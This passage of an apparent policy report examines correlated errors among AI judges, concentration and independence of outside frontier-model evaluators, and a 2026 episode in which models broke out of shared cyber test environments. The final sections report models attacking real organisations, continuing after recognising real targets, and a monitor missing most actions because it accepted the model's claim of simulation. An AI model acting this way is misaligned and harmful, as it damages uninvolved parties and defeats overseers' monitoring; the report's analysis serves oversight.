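Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that much of this evidence could be explained more simply by some questions being harder than others for everyone. They argue that adjusting for accuracy isn't enough to account for this. Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan helped to found the theory.

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 unsafe answers are easy to spot and each of two judges misses 1 percent of them, while 100 are hard and each judge misses 41 percent. Each judge misses 50 answers in total, or 5 percent. Even if the judges err independently within each group, they will miss about 17 of the same answers, nearly all of them hard. That is 1.7 percent of the total, so the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3 even though the judges may share no training.

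Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards using a method from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on both the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The unexplained correlation shrank a great deal, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

Their second experiment shows why this is inconclusive. Researchers have to infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the correlation nearly vanished, because a question that all of those models missed looked hard. When they added other companies' models, some of which got those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They conclude that they can't tell from the Helm data which of the two explanations is right. On the other leaderboard they find some monoculture, since its models form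 clusters that seem to match who built them.

Hossain and colleagues also adjusted for difficulty, and the correlation between leading judges barely changed. But they estimated difficulty from the errors of small open-weight models, which may poorly predict what is hard for the strongest models.

A developer deciding whether two judges are enough can mostly ignore this dispute, because an unsafe answer that both judges miss gets through whatever the reason. But the reason affects the choice of remedy. A model with a different origin may catch the shared misses if they come from a common flaw in training, but if the cases are hard for every model, adding another won't help much and people will have to read those cases.

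### Shared ancestry

Many models are modified copies of the same few originals. Anyone can take a published model's weights and train them further, and faults in the original may survive. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), Ma, Quan and colleagues traced how models descend from one another on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They started with 2,975 models that applications on the site used, then followed the site's records to each model's ancestors and descendants. Of the resulting 109,211 models, 98,436 (about 90 percent) traced back to 161 root models.

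A developer choosing a judge probably has more options than that figure implies. Ma and colleagues started from models already in use and collected all their descendants, so they were bound to find some large families. The dataset includes image models, and it counts a hobbyist's experiment the same as a widely used product. It also lacks the ancestry of closed models, because their makers don't publish it.

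Closed models can share flaws without sharing weights. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that overlapping web data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs may all contribute. The title of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) points to one of these causes, preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that people or other models prefer. When Hossain and colleagues trained three small models this way, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The training lasted only 100 steps, so this is weak evidence about how leading models came to make similar errors.

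A model's family also does not reliably predict which judges will err together. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found a similar difference on one dataset but the reverse on another. In the Helm data, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer in 99.9 percent of cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

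### Self-preference and panels of judges

Earlier studies found that language models favour their own outputs when they grade. Goel and colleagues found that using a different model as the judge only partly solves this problem. They had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The same models also took a multiple-choice version, which the researchers used to measure their actual accuracy and how closely their mistakes resembled each judge's.

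All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model's answers correct 71 percent of the time and a Llama model's answers correct 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice test, with 51 percent to the Qwen model's 41 percent.

This happens at least partly because a judge working from its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. The small developer is most exposed if one provider's model both writes the developer's training data and grades the result. The developer's model may learn the mistakes in that data, and the judge may then approve them.

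A panel of judges from different families can dilute one judge's favouritism by outvoting it, but it can't correct a mistake that most of its members share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is roughly

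n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges on the panel and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for independent judges and 71.8 percent for the best single judge. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Established ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11 percent of the shortfall from independent voting.

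Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which those people disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every individual judge. Both findings can hold because a panel can beat members of similar quality and still do worse than a member that is clearly better than the rest. A developer without labelled answers doesn't know which judge is best, so a panel at least protects it from choosing a bad one.

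A weaker judge with different faults can be as useful as a second strong one. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading judges and small open-weight ones. When two judges have different error rates p₁ and p₂, the share of joint errors is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If a leading judge errs on 8 percent of cases and an open-weight judge errs on 34 percent, they would therefore err together on about 3.6 percent, less than the 4.8 percent for two leading judges. But the mismatched pair would disagree on about 35 percent of cases, compared with 6 or 7 percent for the two leading judges, and people would have to settle every disagreement.

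### Evaluators with the same blind spots

These experiments tested models, not evaluation organisations, but the same arithmetic applies to both. Suppose two evaluators each have a 10 percent chance of overlooking a dangerous hacking ability. The chance that both overlook it is 1 percent if their failures are independent, and 5.5 percent if the correlation between their failures is 0.5. A developer can't take the actual correlation from studies of model judges, so it has to look at what the evaluators have in common.

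Shared benchmarks are the most direct problem. If both evaluators use the same public hacking tasks and none involve cloud systems, neither will discover that the model can break into one. Shared tools can have a similar effect. If the software that lets an AI agent run commands and keep notes limits the agent, every evaluator who uses it will underestimate what the agent can do. Two evaluators that use the same model to analyse their results may also repeat its mistakes.

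Staff who trained at the same laboratory may think of the same attacks and overlook the same alternatives. If two evaluators share a funder, it could stop paying both in the same year, which could make both unavailable. The funder might also influence which dangers they study.

Sharing some tasks is useful because it lets two evaluators compare their results directly. They could agree on a small common set and design the rest of their tests separately.

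### Counting shared misses

A developer can test for independence by giving both checks the same known failures and counting the ones that both miss. Suppose the small developer gives its 200 answers labelled unsafe to two judges, and each misses 10. Independent judges would share half a miss on average (200 × 0.05 × 0.05), and would share three or more only about once in a hundred tests. If these judges share five, the joint miss rate is 2.5 percent, and the correlation is

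r = (0.025 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0475 ≈ 0.47

Staff should then read the five answers. If all five are in the same language or involve the same type of request, the developer knows what the next judge has to be good at. If even people find them hard to classify, another judge may not help.

The average correlation can mislead when there are more than two judges. In one test, Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that judges with a similar bias were wrong together on more cases. The average correlation across all ten judges fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent even though its majority decisions had become less reliable. Counting the cases that a majority of the judges got wrong would have revealed the drop in reliability.

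The source of the known failures also matters. If the main judge originally flagged all 200 answers, it will probably flag nearly all of them again, and the test will find almost no shared misses. The developer needs failures from other sources, such as customer complaints, deliberate attacks by staff, and random samples that people read in full. The developer also needs more failures if the judges are very good. Judges that miss only 1 percent would each miss about two of the 200 answers, too few to reveal much about overlap.

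Evaluators test too few models a year for ordinary work to show how often they miss the same flaws, but a developer can plant flaws for them to find. It might put 20 weaknesses into a copy of its monitoring system and have two evaluators search separately. If each misses five and they fail independently, they would usually miss one or two of the same weaknesses, and four or more only about once in 200 tests. An outsider should choose some of the flaws, because the developer's staff can only plant weaknesses they have thought of.

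## How concentrated is the outside evaluation of frontier models?

A developer that wants two evaluators to search for the same planted flaws first has to find two that are capable of it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps who evaluates frontier models, the most capable ones, by matching every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves, and other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per card.

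The same few organisations carry out the outside evaluations for several developers, and some of them receive money from the developers they help evaluate. Outsiders' 32 percent share of evaluations is a poor guide to how much their tests matter, because it counts an afternoon's run of a public benchmark the same as three weeks of attacks on a monitoring system. If developers run the routine tests and leave the hard ones to outsiders, losing an outside evaluator would matter more than that share suggests.

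The study also finds that a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources funds the evaluators, and that this funding is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce. In a simplified case where ten evaluators each have one funder, drawn at random from ten equally likely ones, some funder would end up with five or more evaluators only about once in 60 tries. Finding such a funder would be good reason to think that chance alone did not produce the pattern.

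Evaluators may share funders for a harmless reason, because few foundations have both a lot of money and an interest in AI risk. But evaluators that share a funder can still lose their income at the same time.

The map covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, and it omits any test that a developer left out of its card. Including the missing entries could raise or lower the measured concentration, since the undisclosed evaluators might be the same few firms or new ones.

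### One evaluator for each risk

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives four examples of specialised private evaluators and two of government agencies, and notes that the private ones often focus on particular risks. Their best-known work divides up roughly like this:

| Evaluator | Type | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Private | Whether models can do long tasks on their own and speed up AI research |
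| Apollo Research | Private | Whether models deceive their developers or pursue hidden goals |
| SecureBio | Private | Help with biological weapons |
| Irregular | Private | Hacking |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government | Several, including hacking and biological weapons |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government | National security risks, including hacking and biological weapons |

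A developer that used all six evaluators equally would have six effective suppliers by the Herfindahl index. The index shows much higher concentration when calculated separately for each risk. The table lists one private specialist in biological weapons, SecureBio, and one in hacking, Irregular, which was at the centre of several incidents in 2026. SecureBio's biologists could not take over Irregular's hacking tests at short notice. The table leaves out smaller firms and new entrants, which would have to qualify before doing this work.

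The two government institutes come closest to being a backup, because each covers several risks. But a developer can't simply hire them, and they have their own priorities. Their results have also rested partly on the same tests. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, noted that both institutes used LAB-Bench (biology questions), Cybench (hacking tasks) and METR's own tasks when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Those models are now old, and the institutes may have written more of their own tests since.

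Outside assessment also involves several different jobs. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that weighing all the evidence about a model's risk takes different skills from trying to break into the developer's systems, and that having one organisation do both has little benefit. That is probably right, but it means a developer can depend on a single supplier for each job as well as for each risk.

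### Why there are so few

Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires people who know the laboratory work and people who can get the best performance out of an AI agent. Developers want to hire these people too. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that market wages may understate what expert evaluators are worth to society, and proposes public institutes that would recruit and pay them.

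A new firm would also struggle to prove its competence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that there are no criteria or institutions yet for certifying AI evaluators. Without certification, the best proof of competence is a record of testing frontier models, which a firm can get only if a developer gives it access.

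Developers have reason to be careful about which evaluators they give access to unreleased models, since anyone who wants to steal a model may target an evaluator that has access to it. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. A five-person firm would have less money to defend itself against the same attackers.

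Short deadlines favour established evaluators too. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded "razor-thin" turnaround times. An evaluator can meet these only if trained staff are free when the model arrives. If an evaluator has two teams and four clients release models in the same fortnight, it has to turn away two clients or assign half a team to each of the four. It could hire two more teams, but someone would have to pay them for the rest of the year.

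Most evaluators can't count on that kind of money. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) looked at twelve African evaluation projects, all of which ran on temporary resources such as research grants and free credits from providers. None documented having dedicated computing power, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate all at once. Kenya's AI safety institute came closest, with only dedicated computing power missing from the public record.

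In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. This makes METR less likely to fail, but it also widens the funding gap between METR and any organisation that might replace it.

### Access or capacity?

METR has argued that the main obstacle is developers' reluctance to give evaluators access. When it tested GPT-4 before launch, as part of the Alignment Research Center, it warned that judging the model reliably would require experiments on its final version, including further training by the testers. A later post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, describes METR's early evaluations as informal pilots and calls for formal access commitments.

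In those years, METR thought that laboratories' willingness to share access and information limited evaluation more than its own capacity or expertise did. It thought this especially true of lighter work, such as reviewing a developer's test plan or having one METR employee observe the developer's practices. An Anthropic employee argued instead that no outside organisation could yet carry out a full audit.

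Both could be right, because they were talking about different amounts of work. METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 supports METR's side. The review needed only one person, so a lack of staff can't have prevented such a review earlier. The summer investigation at OpenAI was limited by both access and staffing. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR and Redwood Research couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had far more records than their staff could read.

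METR appears to still hold at least part of its old view. Its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that outside evaluations typically happen when developers opt in, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This means developers usually decide whether an evaluation happens, but the cited testimony doesn't compare access with capacity.

METR's position has also changed since it first made this comparison. It now has money and, at Anthropic, employee-like access for six of its staff. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. If each of the five wanted a team of six, METR would need 30 people with rare skills. Charnock and colleagues want detailed reports at least every quarter, which would mean at least 20 a year across the five teams. Capacity could therefore soon limit METR more than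 access does, though evaluators that no developer has invited still lack access.

### Payment and ownership

According to Kalkar and colleagues, frontier developers mostly choose their own evaluators and pay for the work. The public has little way to tell whether an evaluator was lenient with a client. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats a model's capabilities as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality buyers can't assess themselves. Buyers rely on scores instead, but they can't check those any better.

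METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer that resented a harsh report could withdraw both. METR could pay for public models out of its $71 million, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model that the owner refused to share.

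Refusing payment also doesn't remove an evaluator's personal ties to AI companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other critics question METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, which addresses concerns about funding but not about personal ties.

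A supplier can lose its neutrality if a client buys a stake in it. Scale AI sold training data to several leading laboratories and ran leaderboards that ranked their models on private tests. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days, the press reported that Google planned to leave, and OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale. Google and OpenAI could buy training data elsewhere, but if a laboratory bought a stake in the only credible tester of some risk, its rivals would have to show that tester their unreleased models or go without the test.

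Funding can cause a milder form of the same problem. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The public learned only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model, that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and admitted that it should have been more open. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement, but readers had to take the score partly on trust.

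Epoch AI's *Our funding* now commits the organisation to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. Disclosure lets readers discount a score if they think they should, but it doesn't give other laboratories the same access to the questions.

### How far the credit rating comparison goes

Kalkar and colleagues compare the market for paid evaluations to the market for credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could try another, so an agency that wanted repeat business had a reason to be lenient. Investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

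Evaluators have a similar incentive, but for a different reason. A bank could shop around because several agencies sold much the same product. A developer with only one specialist for each risk can't do that, but it can often skip the outside test altogether, as the wording of several safety frameworks allows. An evaluator therefore worries less about losing the client to a competitor than about the client skipping outside testing next time.

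Rating agencies could rate a company that hadn't asked, using its published accounts. An evaluator needs permission to test an unreleased model, so it depends on the developer even if it turns down the developer's money. Mistaken evaluations are also less likely to be discovered. Defaults eventually expose bad ratings, but if an evaluator wrongly concludes that a model can't help make a pathogen, years may pass before anyone tries to use it for that, if anyone ever does.

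The history of credit ratings suggests that adding evaluators to reduce concentration could create another problem. If three more firms learned to test for biological risks, developers would have a second source, but they could also pick the most lenient firm, as banks did with rating agencies.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay fees to a separate fund administrator, which would then choose, assign and pay the evaluator. Tech Policy Press has published a similar proposal for a common fund. Under either plan, extra evaluators could serve as backups without competing to please the developer. But every evaluator's income would then depend on one fund, so Kalkar and colleagues ask for advance payment, sufficient reserves and a yearly independent audit.

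### Evaluators inside the developer

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company in an essay to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators similar access. Anthropic's first arrangement, made six days after the essay, was with the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, a specialist AI business Accenture already owns, will lead the partnership's work, which includes attacking models to expose flaws and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each "expect to invest at least $1 billion" over five years to build capacity. Kalkar and colleagues describe this as a partnership to "spin out a full-service evaluation practice", which sounds like a new organisation, but Anthropic's description is less definite. Anthropic admits that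 many details remain open and that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic's deal with Accenture isn't exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Accenture will work with other developers in similar roles, and Anthropic expects laboratories to use several evaluators at once. Accenture could therefore become a real second source of evaluation, with far more staff than any of the specialist evaluators, or one more evaluator that every laboratory shares.

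Accenture's independence is doubtful because Anthropic will fund the work directly, although Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a business built on selling Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group nine months earlier, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before.

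On the day of the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what embedded evaluators need in order to be independent. One of their minimum conditions, which Accenture appears not to meet, is that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. For much the same reason, American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

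Accenture is large enough to afford to lose Anthropic's evaluation work, unlike a small evaluator that gets half its income from one laboratory. If Anthropic's $1 billion all went to Accenture in equal amounts over five years, it would add $200 million a year to revenue of around $70 billion, or less than 0.3 percent. But Accenture would also be risking whatever it earns from helping companies use Claude, which may be worth much more to it than the evaluations.

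METR's arrangement followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and should be financially and operationally independent of the company. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. It adds that Anthropic's employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models.

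### Who decides what the public reads

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more access and can publish without approval. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds employee-level access. According to Infobae, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* notes that the arrangement came after researchers and evaluators had complained about publication restrictions.

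An approval requirement makes a favourable report weaker evidence. If an evaluator on the lowest tier finds problems in three of ten models and the developer blocks those three reports, the public sees seven good results out of seven. That record is misleading even if no report was altered. It is unclear whether Anthropic has ever refused approval, and readers can't rule it out from the published reports alone.

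Two METR reports on Anthropic, both published on 5 November, illustrate a different problem, caused by redaction. The assessment behind them began before the embedded arrangement and ran under broader terms, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

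METR's main finding was that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR based this on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, and that METR's team had some disagreements. Outside readers can't settle those disagreements because they lack the evidence that would help.

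Anthropic gave a reasonable justification for the redactions. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would be commercially harmful and would risk showing others how to go faster. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is better evidence of independence than a contract clause would be, though it is only one case, and METR's broader conclusion was favourable.

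### Deeper access, deeper dependence

Embedded evaluators can see things that no API test would reveal, such as whether anyone reads a monitor's warnings. This may be the only useful kind of outside check for risks that arise inside a developer. But an evaluator becomes harder to replace as it gets to know a developer better. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that working inside laboratories, on terms the laboratories set, makes it normal for evaluation to put developers' interests first.

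If METR left Anthropic, SecureBio and Accenture would remain, but neither is in the top tier with METR. The public would lose the only outsiders who have seen the evidence behind METR's November findings. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

Developers have good reasons to limit the number of outside evaluators, since each one sees trade secrets and takes up staff time. An organisation embedded in several competing laboratories would also be an attractive target for spies. But when most of the evidence has to stay secret, readers can't check the findings as they would those of an ordinary scientific paper. A second evaluator could check them on readers' behalf, but only if the developer showed it the same evidence and let it reach its own conclusion before reading the first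 evaluator's.

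## What happened when several laboratories shared one evaluator in 2026?

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. Irregular, a specialist evaluator in Tel Aviv, had built the test environments for all four laboratories. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find hidden information. The environments should have been sealed off from the internet but weren't, and some models attacked computers outside the simulation.

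For such tests, developers switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests, so the test environment's isolation is the main protection for everyone else.

### How the laboratories found out

The discovery followed OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments and broken into Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this led the company to search its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. It began on 23 July, found worrying runs, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

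Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI models had broken into a real website during one of Irregular's tests (OpenAI, 2026). Irregular also alerted Google in late July to three Gemini runs from May, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real organisation, and nobody notices |
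| April | The earliest of Anthropic's other incidents |
| May | Gemini gets into the systems of three companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic stops its cyber evaluations and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
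| By 7 August | Meta confirms an incident |
| 14 August | Irregular publishes its account |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses a fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three break-ins |

OpenAI and Meta gave no dates for their runs. Meta confirmed its incident, which involved its Muse Spark 1.1 model, after The Information reported it, according to Engadget's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. Google confirmed its incident after a Wall Street Journal story, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Google said it had seen no need to disclose the incident because Gemini did no damage and stopped each time it recognised a real company's systems. It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws, although the three companies had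 not invited anyone.

### The incident that the first review missed

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents occurred across six of those runs, four of them against the same organisation. Anthropic later explained that it had used an AI agent to find the relevant runs, and that the agent had missed a set of them. Staff found the missing runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR's planned investigation of the incidents.

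One of those runs, from January, contained a fourth incident. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the model had accidentally made its task impossible and had tried and failed eight times to quit. It then attacked a real organisation's machine, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

Anthropic next searched about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. This is reassuring, but a Claude model might share the blind spots of the Claude models whose transcripts it reads. When Anthropic tested an existing monitor, built on Opus 4.8, on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the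 model's actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### How rare the attacks were

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the frequency at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic first counted six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. The two figures are compatible, but Anthropic's total may include tests that other organisations built.

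Irregular has not published the number of simulations behind its figure. The known attacks include seven runs at Anthropic, three at Google and at least one each at OpenAI and Meta, for a total of at least 12. If the figure covers all of them, Irregular must have run more than 120,000 advanced simulations. That is possible, since the firm runs thousands before a single release, but outsiders can't check the number.

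A low rate per run also gives little protection to a customer that needs many runs. Suppose a laboratory runs 5,000 simulations before a release, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in a real attack. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. If four laboratories each do 5,000 runs, the chance rises to about 86 percent.

Such attacks are also hard to spot because the models are supposed to be attacking something. Irregular points out that ordinary monitoring software flags most legitimate activity in a hacking test, and that real attacks usually came hundreds of steps into a run.

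### One fault or several?

Irregular and Anthropic describe the problem differently:

| | Irregular | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Extent | One underlying issue, from a single scenario | Four incidents, the first three in three different scenarios |
| Cause | Unintended internet access, and a fictional company name that matched a real website | A misunderstanding between the two companies, and a misconfigured environment |
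| The models' behaviour | Nothing notable about any particular model | Reckless, with reasoning biased towards continuing the task |

Irregular's account focuses on the scenario in which a fictional company had the same name as a little-known website. Irregular's engineers had checked the name but missed the site. This explanation fits OpenAI's incident, one of Anthropic's and at least one of Google's, but not the rest of Anthropic's. In one of those, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 real systems then ran. In another, an internal research model could not reach its simulated target and looked for others online.

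Irregular may have meant only that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed the same problem as the first of Anthropic's incidents, which would remove most of the contradiction. The "underlying issue" may instead be the open internet connection, but then it affected at least three scenarios and did not come from just one. Irregular has not said which it meant.

The companies also haven't settled why the connection was open. Anthropic says that neither side knew about it. An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* says instead that the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on how such tests should run. Better checks of its settings could have helped Irregular catch an accidental connection, but even a perfect check would not have flagged one that Irregular had opened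 on purpose without its customers' knowledge.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September, it said it had put too much weight on those statements. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model had mostly continued until the evidence was unmistakable.

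Even in the name-match scenario, the models seem to have behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and kept attacking, while Gemini, by Google's account, stopped.

### What Irregular declined to answer

Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that on 7 August Irregular refused to say whether the problem had affected other clients. It said there were "no current open issues", but would not explain whether "issues" meant faulty settings or undisclosed incidents. It also did not answer whether its investigation was looking for further incidents.

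Google was another affected client. Irregular later said that it had notified all the relevant laboratories in late July, so it must have known about Google by then. It may have been keeping a client's confidence, but anyone who relied on its public statements in August would have believed for six weeks that only three laboratories were involved.

Irregular opens its own post by saying that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) dates the post to 14 August, five weeks before Google commented, so the statement was wrong unless Irregular added it later. Irregular also doesn't give the total number of real attacks in the post.

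### What sharing an evaluator changed

Because the laboratories shared an evaluator, its mistake affected all four. None of them is known to have noticed an attack before Anthropic's search. Google's runs went undetected for about two months, and Anthropic's January run for about seven months.

Sharing an evaluator also meant that one laboratory's discovery could help warn the others. Irregular could check its other clients' runs as soon as Anthropic reported the problem, and it told OpenAI within two days. If each laboratory had used a different evaluator, Anthropic's discovery would not have shown whether the other three evaluators' environments had the same fault, though they might not have had it.

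Anthropic could carry out its search because it had the transcripts. A small developer that receives only a score would have had to wait for the evaluator to notify it. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that contracts let a customer find out later whether its tests ran on a faulty setup. The evaluator would need to have recorded the configuration of every run to provide this information.

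An open connection may also distort the test result, because a model that spends hours attacking the wrong company fails the test, which looks like a lack of ability. The dozen or so known runs are too few to change a score much. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced a correction to its test results when it disclosed the incidents.

### How long testing stopped

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that external evaluations had resumed but does not give the date, so the pause in those lasted at most 39 days. Irregular had paused the affected tests for OpenAI by 4 August, and neither company has announced when they restarted.

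A second evaluator would not have shortened Anthropic's pause, because the pause applied to all external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. The most obvious substitute, the British government's AISI, had also paused its own highest-risk cyber tests after a separate incident in late July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of its evaluation work could resume that week, about nine weeks after it had stopped those tests. The chance that a standby is unavailable when the main supplier is also unavailable (q in the standby rule) was clearly not small that August.

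No laboratory appears to have blamed the pause for a delayed release. Anthropic had published a system card for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, by 9 September, so any delay to them was probably short.

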